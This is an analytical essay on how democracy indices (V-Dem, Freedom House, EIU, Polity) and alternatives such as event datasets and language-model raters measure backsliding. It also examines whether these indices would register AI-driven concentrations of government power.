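Experts' nationality also affects their ratings. In *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (2024), Bush and Platas asked Ugandan and foreign experts to score Uganda on Freedom House's 25 questions. The Ugandans' totals were about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. In V-Dem's data, nationals gave higher ratings than foreigners on 43 of 71 indicators, lower ratings on 14, and similar ratings on the other 14. But Coppedge and colleagues report that domestic experts tend to give lower ratings than foreign ones. The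 direction of the difference seems to vary with the question and the country, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

An expert's nationality rarely changes, so it can create a trend in ratings only if the mix of experts changes. Suppose nationals rate a country 0.3 points higher than foreigners do, and a panel of five goes from four nationals to two. The average rating would fall by 0.12 even if nothing in the country had changed, though the measurement model would correct for some of this.

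Little and Meng also suggested that raters in the United States might share a media echo chamber. Freedom House replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that most of its analysts live elsewhere. Pessimism confined to the United States is therefore less likely to affect its scores, but analysts in different countries can still read the same international coverage.

### The test that is missing

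V-Dem's own team, which has a stake in the answer, ran most of the tests on its data. The tests by Weidmann and by Bush and Platas are exceptions. The larger problem is that nobody has shown the same experts the same evidence many years apart, which would be the most direct way to detect a shared change in their standards.

V-Dem's anchoring vignettes, which ask experts to rate imaginary countries, could be used to test whether experts have become more pessimistic. Each expert gets vignettes for a random fifth of the questions, so the chance of getting those for a given question in both of two years is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With about 900 experts per question worldwide, about 36 would rate the same imaginary country twice, if all of them took part in both years and V-Dem kept the vignette. Across the 23 expert-coded indicators in the EDI, that would give more than 800 pairs of answers. This should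 be enough to detect a fairly small worldwide shift, but a single country would usually have only a handful of pairs.

None of the existing tests involved news about AI. Experts who spend a year reading that AI will let leaders govern without the cooperation of officials might begin to doubt the legislature's oversight even in countries where nothing has changed. If Weidmann's finding also holds for news about AI, this pessimism would mostly affect answers to the questions most closely related to the news, and a real shift of power would affect many of the same questions.

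### How to check a fall in a score

A reader who sees a fall in one of V-Dem's indices should first find the indicators behind it, and then use V-Dem's coder-level dataset to see whether the same people rated both years. Here is an invented example for one indicator:

| Expert | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | left |
| E | 4 | left |
| F | not yet recruited | 2 |
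| G | not yet recruited | 2 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The average fell by 0.8, although no expert who rated both years saw a change. If F and G have since rated 2024 and also given it a 2, they are stricter than D and E. If they gave it a 3, they did see a decline, which raises the question of why A, B and C did not.

When the returning experts have lowered their ratings, the next step is to compare the new release with the previous one. An expert who lowered only the rating for 2025 thinks that something happened that year. One who also lowered the ratings for 2020 to 2024 has either become stricter or learned something new about those years. The ratings alone don't show which, but a search for recent revelations might. Repeated vignette answers would also help, in the rare cases where the same expert has rated the same vignette before and after the ratings fell.

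The reader should then check whether the same indicator fell by a similar amount in dozens of other countries, which would suggest that experts have become more pessimistic. A fall in only one country, following publicly documented events such as the dismissal of inspectors general, is much harder to attribute to pessimism.

A final test is to compare scores on specific questions with scores on vague ones. The eight questions that Marquardt and colleagues singled out include ones about media bias, whether an election was free and fair overall, and whether the legislature questions officials. If scores fell only on vague questions like these, and not on specific ones about banned parties or election boycotts, pessimism is a plausible explanation.

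This last check can also lead a reader to dismiss a real decline, because specific questions often concern acts that leave a public trace. A shift of power through obedient software might lower only the vaguer ratings, just as a change in the experts' mood would. To tell the two apart, the reader would need evidence that does not depend on the experts, such as procurement contracts, staffing figures, or records of how often officials overrule the software.

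## Measuring democracy from observable facts, events and language models

Anyone who doubts expert ratings can choose a measure that relies on them less. Some datasets sort countries into democracies and dictatorships by fixed rules. Statistical models can predict an index's score from election results, event datasets list what governments did and when, and language models can answer V-Dem's questions in place of experts. Most of these options are free or nearly free, but they vary widely in what has to happen in a country before they show a change.

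### Rules that classify countries

The best-known rule-based measure is the one that Przeworski and his co-authors created. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland extended it in *Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited* (2010). To count as a democracy, a country has to meet four conditions:

- Voters elect the chief executive, either directly or through a body they have elected.
- Voters elect the legislature.
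- More than one party competes in elections.
- Power has changed hands through an election, under the same rules that brought the losing side to office.

Public records are enough to check the first three conditions, but a dictator who is sure of winning can meet them. The fourth condition is meant to rule out such dictators, because a ruling party that has lost an election and left office has shown that elections can remove it.

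This condition misclassifies democracies whose voters keep choosing the same party. The dataset classifies Botswana as a dictatorship, despite its regular multiparty elections, because the ruling party had never lost. When the party lost in 2024, it left office peacefully, which suggests that Botswana had been a democracy for some time. Under this rule, the correct label for Botswana in 1990 depends on an election 34 years later. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, and the dataset classifies those years as democratic because the party eventually lost and left office. Cheibub and his co-authors flag doubtful cases like Botswana so that users can reclassify them.

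New democracies are especially likely to get the wrong label. If incumbents lose a third of fair elections, the chance that no incumbent has lost after *n* elections is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 30% after three elections and 13% after five.

The rule can also be too lenient, because a country that has already passed the test can still be classified as a democracy while its government weakens the courts and the press.

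Boix, Miller and Rosato drop the turnover condition and classify Botswana as a democracy. They require that elections be free and fair and that at least half of adult men have the right to vote. But somebody has to decide whether each election was free and fair, which brings back some of the judgment that the turnover rule avoids.

The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which Svend-Erik Skaaning, John Gerring and Henrikas Bartusevičius introduced in 2015, replaces the yes-or-no label with a series of steps. A country reaches a step only if it also meets the conditions of every step below it.

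| Score | What the country adds at this step |
|---|---|
| 0 | No national elections |
| 1 | Elections, but with one party or none |
| 2 | Several parties compete for the legislature |
| 3 | Several parties compete for the executive too |
| 4 | The opposition could win if it had enough votes |
| 5 | All men (or all women) can vote |
| 6 | All adults can vote |

Later versions add a seventh step for political liberties. Each score has a definite meaning, whereas many different combinations of strengths and weaknesses can produce the same average. Switzerland, for example, stays at 5 until 1971, when women gained the vote in federal elections. Most steps need little judgment, but a coder can't decide step 4 from the election result alone, because an opposition that loses badly may have faced a rigged contest or may simply have been unpopular.

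Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) consider yes-or-no measures insufficient for studying recent declines in democracy (*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*). Most governments accused of backsliding have kept their elections, opposition parties and legislatures, so their countries' labels do not change. The Lexical Index is finer-grained but has a similar limit, because a full democracy has to lose a whole institution or freedom before its score drops. These measures are better suited to studying when countries became or stopped being democracies.

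### Predicting an index from election facts

Weitzel and colleagues used observable facts to estimate what score an index would have given each country if the index's producers had kept translating facts into scores as they did before 2000. They call this method observable-to-subjective score mapping.

They started with 26 facts about each of 167 countries. Most concern elections:

- the vote and seat shares of the largest parties
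- how many elections in a row the country has held
- whether several parties competed
- whether power changed hands
- what share of the population can vote

They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the cases through a series of tests, such as whether the largest party won more than 60% of the seats, and assigns each case a predicted score.

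Weitzel and colleagues trained the model only on data from before 2000, when raters had no reason to expect a wave of backsliding. These data start in 1900 for V-Dem's EDI and Polity, and in 1972 for Freedom House. The researchers then gave the model the facts for 2000 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the published scores. If an index declined only because raters had become more pessimistic, the predictions should show no decline.

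In 2001, one of the first years the model was not trained on, the predicted world average for the EDI was 0.498, the same as the actual average. The next table shows the results for later years, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Index | Peak of published average | Fall since then | Peak of predicted average | Fall by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI | 0.531 (2012) | 0.037 by 2022 | 0.553 (2017) | 0.011 |
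| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.005 by 2018 | 0.710 (2016) | 0.022 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.060 by 2022 | 0.652 (2017) | 0.011 |

The predictions show a small, late decline. For the EDI, the predicted decline starts five years after the published one, is less than a third as large, and is small compared with the model's margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues suggest "stasis" as a better headline than "backsliding".

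Freedom House's scores differ most from the predictions. This may be because Freedom House changed its method in the 2006 edition, when it reworded several questions and went from 14 analysts to 23. By the 2023 edition it had 128. A model trained on years before 1988 also diverges from Freedom House's scores in the early 1990s, soon after Gastil stopped producing them. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that Freedom House's scores probably don't measure change over time reliably.

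That conclusion may be too strong. A change of method in a single year should produce a sudden gap, but the gap grew steadily, from 0.021 in 2005 to 0.115 in 2022. Freedom House starts from the previous year's scores, so new criteria could have taken years to have their full effect. But real losses of civil liberties would produce the same pattern, because the 26 facts don't cover speech, courts or the press.

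Like Little and Meng, Weitzel and colleagues expect such losses to show up eventually in election results, and they question how much the losses mattered if they do not. They also checked whether the model could detect a downturn at all by training it on periods in which democracy was spreading. It still predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s.

The model's results for individual countries are less reassuring. It rates Hungary, India, Turkey, Thailand and the Philippines, among others, more favorably than the EDI does. Some experts may have rated these countries too harshly, but several are standard examples of elected leaders tightening their control, including Hungary, whose decline even Little and Meng accept. The model is therefore better for checking a world average than for showing that a particular government has not eroded democracy.

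The model also assumes that facts mean the same thing in every period. If a ruling party won 55% of the vote in 1995 and again in 2020, the model treats the two results alike, even if the party had taken over most television stations in between. A shift of power through AI would be even harder to detect, because the pre-2000 data used to train the model contains no examples of one.

This method is cheap to use but takes some statistical skill. Weitzel and colleagues have published their data, and anyone can extend the predictions by adding new election results. But the predictions can change only slowly, because most of the facts they are based on change only when a country votes.

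### Recording events

Event datasets record individual events over time rather than scoring countries. The Democratic Erosion Consortium, a network of more than 70 universities, publishes the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, which is free to download. The current version has 22,507 events in 152 countries from 2000 to 2023, according to the consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025).

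An event is something that happened in a particular month or year and fits one of the codebook's categories. The categories belong to four types:

- precursors, which often come before erosion, such as a president's verbal attack on the courts
- symptoms, which are erosion itself, such as packing a court with loyal judges
- resistance, such as a court blocking a decree
- destabilising events, which threaten an autocratic government, such as a coup

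Whether an event is a precursor or a symptom often depends on whether an institution changed. Replacing a few officials with allies is a precursor, but it was a symptom when Nepal's leader put the agencies that investigate tax evasion and money laundering under his own office in 2018.

Turkey in 2013 is a good example of how news becomes data. That May, people began protesting against the government's plans for urban development. The state responded with violence, and in June and July it arrested, threatened and harassed doctors, lawyers and journalists. A student taking the consortium's course on democratic erosion might include these arrests in a case study of Turkey, or a Freedom House analyst might describe them in the annual report. A trained coder then turns the passage into a row of data and, for a student's case study, looks for a source such as a news article to confirm it. The codebook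 uses these arrests to explain how to enter dates, and its rules suggest how a coder would fill in the rest:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country | Turkey |
| Start and end | June 2013 to July 2013 |
| Description | Doctors, lawyers and journalists arrested, threatened and harassed |
| Type | Symptom |
| Category | Curtailed civil liberties, or media repression for the journalists |
| Actor and target | A central government body; civil society |
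| Source | Author, title, date and publisher of the article |
| Unconfirmed | Marked only if the coder finds no reliable source |

Each row has one category, so a coder could reasonably enter the journalists' arrests in a separate row, which would raise the count for Turkey by one although nothing more had happened. Police beatings would go in another row as state violence, and the protests in another as resistance.

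*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) uses such events to explain why other measures disagree about Turkey. V-Dem's score fell sharply after 2012, while Little and Meng's averaged index hardly moved. The dataset shows bursts of events in 2013 and in 2016, when the government declared a state of emergency and arrested opponents after a failed coup. Little and Meng's index could not reflect most of these events. Seven of the index's 12 facts had the same value for Turkey in every year from 2000 to 2020, according to the supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion*.

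The events make V-Dem's lower score for Turkey easier to believe, but they do not confirm it independently. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Case selection* explains that earlier versions of the dataset included a country only if its score on V-Dem's LDI had dropped far enough. The current version dropped this rule, but most of its new events come from reports by Freedom House, whose analysts also score the countries. An event dataset can show what the experts were reacting to, but it is much weaker evidence that their scores are correct.

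Counting events is riskier than reading about them, because the count depends on how many events someone recorded. Suppose 20 relevant events happen in a country every year. If journalists and students record a fifth of them, the dataset contains 4. If a newspaper then opens an investigations desk and the share rises to three fifths, the dataset contains 12. Erosion would appear to have tripled, although the government's behaviour did not change. A government could also make its record look better by shutting the newspaper down.

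The dataset's growth shows how large this effect can be. The total rose from 5,985 events in the previous version to 22,507, mostly because the consortium coded Freedom House's reports for the first time. The supplement to *An Events-Based Approach* acknowledges that an earlier rise in events, up to a peak in 2018, may partly reflect better coverage of recent years.

Counts also don't measure severity. As Baron and colleagues point out, a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest each count as a single event. A user comparing years should use one version, one country and one category, and check how thoroughly coders covered each year. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED)*, the data include the last year coded for each country and the number of student case studies behind its events.

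Several categories could cover AI-driven shifts of power. If a president set up an AI office that took over the work of an independent agency, a coder could record the creation of a parallel structure. The category for reduced legislative oversight also covers an executive who rules without meaningful input from the legislature, even if no law changes. But no category covers a government's dependence on a private supplier. A coder could record a bribe from the supplier as corruption, but would have no obvious category for a contract that the ministry depends on too heavily to cancel.

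### Language models as raters

A language model can answer the same questions as V-Dem's experts for far less money. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on 53 V-Dem indicators for 171 countries, a total of 9,063 questions per model. Each question included the country's name, the year 2023 and V-Dem's exact wording and answer scale. The whole test cost less than €150, while the paper estimates that human coders would have cost tens of thousands of euros.

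Weidmann and colleagues chose V-Dem data released after both models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised the scores. For each country, they calculated the correlation between a model's 53 answers and the experts' scores. It averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. The models' answers were therefore a fair guide to which institutions were stronger and weaker in a given country.

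But each model also leaned consistently in one direction. GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.28 points lower than the experts' and were lower in about 80% of countries. Llama's averaged 0.50 points higher and were higher in 97%. Both models were close to the experts where the experts agreed with one another, and further away where they disagreed. Weidmann and colleagues examined El Salvador and Niger because a model had done badly there. Its errors on easily observed matters, such as banned parties, were as large as its errors on obscure ones, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain them.

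Averaging the two models reduced the overall difference from the experts to about 0.1. This worked because the models happened to lean in opposite directions, which a user cannot count on. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test with three newer models, and all three leaned towards pessimism. One of them, JEV, chooses from a list of answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. The table includes the older models, whose answers they rescored.

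| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Average difference | Same answer as V-Dem | Same answer where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |

The last column matters most to someone looking for a decline. V-Dem's answer changed between 2022 and 2023 in only 877 of the 9,041 cases that could be scored. Copying V-Dem's 2022 answers would therefore have matched 90% of its 2023 answers, far more than any of the models did. Copying would have missed every change, but the models matched only about a third of the changed answers. Even those matches do not show that a model detected a change, because neither study also asked the models to rate 2022. A model could have given the same answer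 for both years and matched the 2023 answer by luck.

The newer models may also have had an advantage, because their training ended after V-Dem published the 2023 scores and they may have memorized some of them. But Denney and DiGiuseppe used low-cost models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and stronger models that can search for evidence might do better.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At the prices that Denney and DiGiuseppe report, running all 9,063 questions through GPT-6 Luna would cost about 11 cents. But a user would need to use several models, and should not rely on the probabilities the models assign to their answers. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91%, but those answers matched V-Dem's 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem.

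A model with a constant bias could still show a trend correctly, just as a consistently strict expert can. But replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna partway through a series would raise the average answer by about 0.19 points even if no country had changed. Anyone who builds a series this way has to rate all the years with the same model, and re-rate them all with another when that model is no longer available.

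Language models do not settle the dispute over whether experts have become too pessimistic either. They learn about politics largely from text written by people, including news stories about backsliding and probably V-Dem's own reports. If that text has become more pessimistic, the models' ratings may have too. Anyone assessing whether a government depends on an AI company also has a particular reason not to rely on that company's model alone.

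A more promising use is to have models supply evidence and leave the scoring to people. V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their answers. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that a model with web access gather background information with references for each country, year and indicator. Experts would then check and rank this information. Maerz and Weidmann plan a pilot on version 16 of V-Dem's data, limited to influential indicators that respond to events, and then an experiment within the coding for version 17.

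If this works, a reader could see whether an expert lowered a score because of a new event or because they had become stricter. A second expert could also use the evidence to check the score.

However, if all five experts on a country read the same machine-written summary, they would all miss whatever it left out, and V-Dem's measurement model cannot correct an error that all the experts share. V-Dem could measure this effect by giving the summaries to a random half of the experts and comparing how much the experts within each half disagreed.

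### When no rule, election result or public event changes

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a tax authority that depends on one company's AI, ministers stop proposing laws the company dislikes. No law changes, the next election is close and fair, and nobody resigns or goes to court. The table shows what would have to happen before each method could detect the shift.

| Method | Cost to the user | Earliest possible trace |
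|---|---|---|
| Rule-based classification | Free | The opposition can no longer compete or take office |
| Predicted score | Free data, some statistical skill | An election with different vote shares or turnover |
| Event dataset | Free, but it ends in 2023 | A public act, such as a dismissal, a lawsuit or a leak |
| Language model as rater | Cents to a few hundred euros | Published text that describes the dependence |

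The first two methods might never register the company's influence, since the company can keep it whichever party wins. But if a former minister described the company's threats in 2030, coders could add an event dated 2027 to the next version of an event dataset. A language model would also miss the influence until the minister gave that account, unless somebody had already written about the dependence.

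V-Dem's experts might hear of the shift earlier through their contacts and lower their ratings, so the EDI would fall while the score predicted from election facts stayed the same. Such a gap in one country would be a good reason to investigate, but it could not confirm the shift, because experts who had merely become more pessimistic would produce the same gap.

Language models may be more useful for reading documents than for rating countries from memory. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, GPT-6 Luna read descriptions of 37,709 terrorist incidents and chose the same type of attack as human coders 71% of the time, or 74% when it had the codebook's definitions. A researcher could have a model search thousands of procurement contracts for clauses that stop a ministry from inspecting its AI system or moving its data to another supplier, and check the results by hand. This could reveal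 growing dependence before any expert or journalist noticed it. But contracts don't show whose decision stands when an official and the system disagree. To learn that, researchers would need a log of the decisions officials tried to overrule, which a ministry may not keep.

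## Checking which index questions an AI-driven shift would move

An expert can lower a country's score only by answering the questions that the index's producer asks, even if the expert knows whose decision stands whenever a ministry's officials disagree with its AI system. Most of these questions are public, so a reader can work out how far each of the four test cases would move each index if the raters knew everything. This check doesn't cover how much the raters could find out.

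In this check, a headline score counts as moved if it falls by at least 0.05 on the EDI or LDI, which is V-Dem's own threshold. The minimum fall is 3 points for Freedom House and 0.2 for the EIU, the size of their cuts to the US score in 2025, and 2 points for Polity, because trained coders often differ by one. The check lowers each answer that a shift affects by one point at Freedom House, half a point at the EIU, and half the indicator's range at V-Dem. Half the range is a large fall, slightly more than the United States lost on oversight by other state bodies between 2023 and 2025.

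### Whether the EDI measures who holds power

V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power de facto. The elected officials component of the EDI is the obvious place to measure this. Several of its 20 indicators concern practice as well as law, such as whether the head of government appoints the cabinet in practice. But the 20 indicators cover only how people reach office, who appoints and dismisses ministers, and how the legislature is made up. One compares the head of state's power with the head of government's, so the component could fall if an unelected king began to choose the ministers. No indicator covers what ministers can decide once in office.

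Our World in Data's *Elected officials index* (2026) reproduces V-Dem's description of the component, which counts a prime minister as elected if parliament approved them, even if parliament cannot dismiss them.

The EDI's own definition is similar. It requires that elections "affect the composition of the chief executive of the country", a wording taken from V-Dem and quoted in *Varietys of Democracy*, Fábrica de Datos Laborales' guide to a labour database. Composition means who holds the office, not what the office controls. Dahl's concept of polyarchy went further. In the Economist Intelligence Unit's summary, the last of its eight requirements is that "government policies depend on votes and other expressions of preference", which none of the EDI's five components measures directly.

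Two changes to the same country illustrate this. It starts with scores of 0.90 for expression, association and clean elections and 1 for suffrage and elected officials, so its EDI is 0.83.

In one version, the government starts to harass journalists, and freedom of expression falls to 0.70. The product of the components is then 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.567, and their weighted sum is 0.875. The EDI is the average of the two, 0.72.

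In the other version, a company that runs the government's AI systems gains a veto over policy, and ministers drop any bill it dislikes. Journalists can still write what they want, parties can organise, officials count the votes honestly, and voters still elect people to the same offices. No component of the EDI changes, so it stays at 0.83.

The EDI stays at 0.83 because the experts are never asked about the veto, not because of the formula. If the elected officials component measured control over policy, a fall from 1 to 0.75 would lower the EDI to 0.72, as far as the attack on the press did.

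### AI that obeys the executive

When AI replaces officials, police and soldiers, a president no longer depends on people who could refuse an order. Freedom House's guidance on due process covers whether security officials "operate professionally, independently, and accountably". AI police systems that cannot refuse orders are not independent, so an analyst could deduct a point. Freedom House's question about who determines policy is less suited to detecting this shift, because an elected president would be determining more of it.

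An AI-driven shift could even raise a country's score on some questions. EIU gives a full point to a country whose civil service is "willing to and capable of implementing government policy", and an obedient AI system would fit that description. If the civil service score rose by half a point and the checks and balances score fell by half a point, the country's total would not change.

The gain could also be much larger, because the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) treats the civil service question as critical. If a country scores 0 on it, the EIU takes an extra point off its score for the functioning of government. A country that went from 0 to 1 by replacing a failing bureaucracy with AI would gain 1.7 points in that category and 0.34 in the total. Its citizens might get better services, but the higher score would hide the loss of civil servants who could refuse orders.

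Polity bases its measure of limits on the executive on how far a ruler must take other people's preferences into account, which is close to the right concept. But the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* tells coders to score only "institutionalized constraints", which it distinguishes from "irregular limitations such as the threat or actuality of coups and assassinations". So a president who no longer had to fear a mutiny would keep the same score. The score could fall in countries prone to coups, though, because the military counts as a limit there.

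V-Dem's wording is the most useful for this case because experts can lower their answer before anybody has broken the law. It asks how likely an auditor, prosecutor or ombudsman would be to investigate if members of the executive broke the law. If AI replaced the auditors too, this indicator would fall and the LDI would drop by about 0.03. V-Dem's indicator for rigorous and impartial public administration might rise at the same time, since software can treat similar cases more consistently than officials do.

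V-Dem's presidentialism index would add little to the LDI, although it sounds better suited to the case. Its nine indicators cover the courts, the legislature, the election authority and oversight of the executive, but not whether police or civil servants could refuse an order.

### Dependence on a company

Freedom House has three questions that fit a company with a hold over the government, though none fits perfectly:

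- On who determines policy, its guidance mentions interference by "nonstate actors, including criminal gangs and insurgent groups". A software company is a nonstate actor, but it is not much like the examples. The guidance does mention economic threats, but only from foreign governments.
- On domination by outside forces, the guidance covers groups that intimidate voters or politicians or offer them "bribes or other incentives". A company that hinted at higher prices might qualify. One that said nothing, because ministers already knew the risk, would not.
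- On openness, the guidance includes "effective competition in the awarding of government contracts", which a ministry loses when it cannot change supplier.

Losing one point on each of the three questions would lower the total by 3, just enough to count. But the US scores on the last two questions stayed the same in 2025, when Elon Musk was both a major contractor and an official with influence over agencies. Freedom House's analysts may therefore need evidence of more than dependence before they lower a score.

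EIU's question is the closest match in any index. It asks whether economic, religious or other domestic groups "exercise significant political power, parallel to democratic institutions". The published answer key gives 1 point for yes and 0 for no, which would raise a country's score for having an oligarchy. This is almost certainly a misprint, but outsiders cannot check how EIU's analysts score the question.

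EIU has a different question for foreign influence, and it carries more weight. It covers whether "foreign powers and organisations" determine important functions or policies, and it is another of the critical questions. Half a point off this answer brings a further deduction of half a point from the category. The same company could therefore cost its home country less than it cost its foreign customers:

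| Supplier | Answers that fall by half a point | Fall in EIU's total |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Whether elected representatives determine policy; power of domestic groups | 0.14 |
| Foreign | Whether elected representatives determine policy; power of foreign powers and organisations | 0.24 |

The larger figure depends on an analyst counting a company as a foreign organisation. EIU's notes on this question mention only foreign troops, protectorates and decisions by a foreign power, so an analyst might not.

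EIU treats the influence of powerful interest groups and the wealthy as relevant to its democracy index. Its press release for the 2024 index partly blamed them for weak scores for the functioning of government, which had the lowest world average of the five categories, at 4.53.

V-Dem's LDI would not move, because its questions about legislatures and auditors concern unconstitutional, illegal or unethical conduct, and a minister who quietly drops a bill has broken no rule. Polity's score would also stay the same, or rise if its coders treated the company as a limit on the executive.

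### Decisions that officials only sign

Elected leaders who approve whatever an AI system recommends do not determine policy, so the wording of Freedom House's question about who determines policy covers this case. The question's guidance fits less well, because it mostly lists actors who might interfere with elected leaders, such as generals, gangs and foreign governments, and nobody is interfering here. An analyst who went by the wording alone might take off one point. The analyst might take off another for openness if citizens could no longer find out how the state reached its decisions, which would lower the score by 2 points in total.

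EIU would probably lower the same two answers, on who determines policy and how open the government is, which would reduce the score by 0.14. In the same press release, it complained that "governments outsource decision-making to non-elected bodies". It presumably meant central banks, regulators and similar bodies, but an analyst who objects to handing decisions to an agency has even more reason to object to handing them to software.

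The indicator in V-Dem's LDI most likely to fall is the one for transparent laws with predictable enforcement, because people cannot plan around rules that nobody can explain to them. This would lower the LDI by only about 0.01. The legislature could still summon and question ministers, who would still answer, and V-Dem has no question about whether ministers understand the decisions they are defending.

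Polity's examples of strong limits on the executive include a legislature that initiates most important legislation. A legislature would still meet that description if its members introduced bills written by AI.

### A state that needs its citizens less

The indices measure whether the state allows citizens to vote, strike and protest, but not whether it has to respond when they do. They can therefore miss a loss of bargaining power, since strikes can remain legal even when they no longer put pressure on the government.

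Freedom House's guidance on economic opportunity includes the question of whether revenue from large state industries benefits the general population or "only a privileged few". Its example is the energy sector, but the question would also apply to a state that relied on income from AI. The answer would change once the government kept that income for a small group, but not while it only had the power to do so.

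The EIU index may give the earliest signal, through a survey question about how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives. A country gets 1 point if more than 70% report a great deal and half a point if 50–70% do. People who lost their jobs to AI might well feel less in control, and if the country lost half a point as a result, its overall score would fall by 0.07. But a generous state income could make people feel more in control, and the share reporting a great deal can fall from 95% to 71% without changing the score.

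### Questions inside and outside V-Dem's headline indices

Freedom House and EIU count all their questions in their total scores. V-Dem collects far more information than it uses in the EDI or LDI, and neither index includes two of its most relevant questions.

One V-Dem question covers how far political power depends on socioeconomic position. It feeds into the Egalitarian Democracy Index, one of V-Dem's five democracy indices, which combines the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) with measures of equality. If the example country's score on this question fell by half the question's range, its Egalitarian Democracy Index would fall by about 0.04 and its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) would not change.

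The other question is which groups the regime depends on to stay in power. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the questions about the regime, and none of the five democracy indices uses it. Of all the questions in the four projects, it comes closest to asking who could refuse. The possible answers include the military, the state bureaucracy, business elites and the urban working class. An expert could stop choosing the military and the bureaucracy once AI had replaced them, and workers once the state no longer needed them. A company's veto would be harder to record, because many governments already depend on business elites, and adding one company to that group would not change the answer. An expert also could not name an AI system, because it is not one of the possible answers.

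The table estimates the effect of each indicator on the LDI, assuming that the components move in proportion to the indicators' weights.

| V-Dem indicator | Index it enters | Fall in the LDI if it loses half its range |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature investigates the executive | LDI | 0.04 |
| Other state bodies oversee the executive | LDI | 0.03 |
| Transparent laws with predictable enforcement | LDI | 0.01 |
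| Rigorous and impartial public administration | LDI | under 0.01 |
| Power distributed by socioeconomic position | Egalitarian Democracy Index | 0 |
| Groups the regime depends on | None of the five | 0 |

Impartial administration has so little effect on the LDI because it is one of ten indicators of equality before the law, which is a third of the liberal component. An expert who saw that software had changed how the state treats people would record the change in one of the questions that affect the LDI least.

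### Cases against indices

"Indicator" in the next table means that at least one answer inside the index would change, but the headline score would fall by less than the minimum. All entries assume fully informed raters.

| Case | EDI | LDI | Freedom House | EIU | Polity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that obeys replaces people | Nothing | Indicator (0.03) | Indicator (1 point) | Indicator, or a rise | Nothing, unless the country is prone to coups |
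| 2. The state depends on a company | Nothing | Nothing | Headline (3 points) | Indicator if the company is domestic (0.14), headline if foreign (0.24) | Nothing, or a rise |
| 3. Officials sign what AI decides | Nothing | Indicator (0.01) | Indicator (2 points) | Indicator (0.14) | Nothing |
| 4. The state needs citizens less | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing at first | Indicator (0.07) | Nothing |

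The EDI, which V-Dem uses to decide which countries are autocratizing, does not change in any of the four cases. Freedom House and the EIU detect dependence on a company better than V-Dem does because they ask directly who determines policy. V-Dem is better at detecting the loss of internal watchdogs.

These entries depend on how raters read the questions. A Freedom House analyst convinced that elected leaders had lost all control could cut the score for who determines policy from 4 to 0, which would change the headline result in the third case too. An analyst who followed the guidance closely might not change any scores.

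### What an expert could observe

Real raters know much less than the table assumes. Freedom House says its analysts use news, field research, contacts in the country, and reports by governments and non-governmental organisations. These sources are good for finding out about arrests, court rulings and rigged elections, because the victims want to be heard. They are less likely to reveal a private veto, which has few witnesses, most of whom gain from keeping quiet.

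How much an expert could find depends on how the company gets its way. Suppose a minister is preparing a tax that the government's AI supplier opposes:

| What happens | Who knows | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| The company threatens in public to withdraw its services | Everyone | News reports |
| The company warns the minister in a private meeting | A handful of people | An entry in the minister's diary, a leak, or testimony years later |
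| The minister expects trouble and never proposes the tax | The minister | Nothing |

An expert could also look for proposals that ministers announced and then abandoned, but governments abandon proposals for many reasons, including cost, opposition within the party and ordinary lobbying.

Raters can score an informal veto when it is well known. EIU raised Lebanon's score for 2025 partly because government there worked better, and noted that the weakening of Hizbullah had eased "external veto constraints" on political decisions. But Hizbullah is an armed party with seats in parliament, and its power to block decisions was well known, whereas a veto exercised by a supplier's lawyers would be much less conspicuous.

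The other cases leave more evidence. Staff numbers, police budgets and tenders for AI systems are often public, so an expert could see that AI was replacing officials, but not whether it would obey an unlawful order. People inside a ministry could detect deference to AI by noticing that officials never turn down its recommendations. Tax statistics show where the state's money comes from. But the expert has to look for this evidence, and someone hired to rate courts or legislatures has little reason to read procurement notices.

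If one rater finds out, the effect on the score depends on the scoring method. At V-Dem, an expert who lowers the rating after hearing a former minister's story will move the estimate only a little if no other expert does so. At Freedom House, an analyst who knows the story can tell it at the review meeting and persuade everyone else. Because the meeting is private, a confident but mistaken analyst can also persuade the others, but discussion is the better method when few people know a fact.

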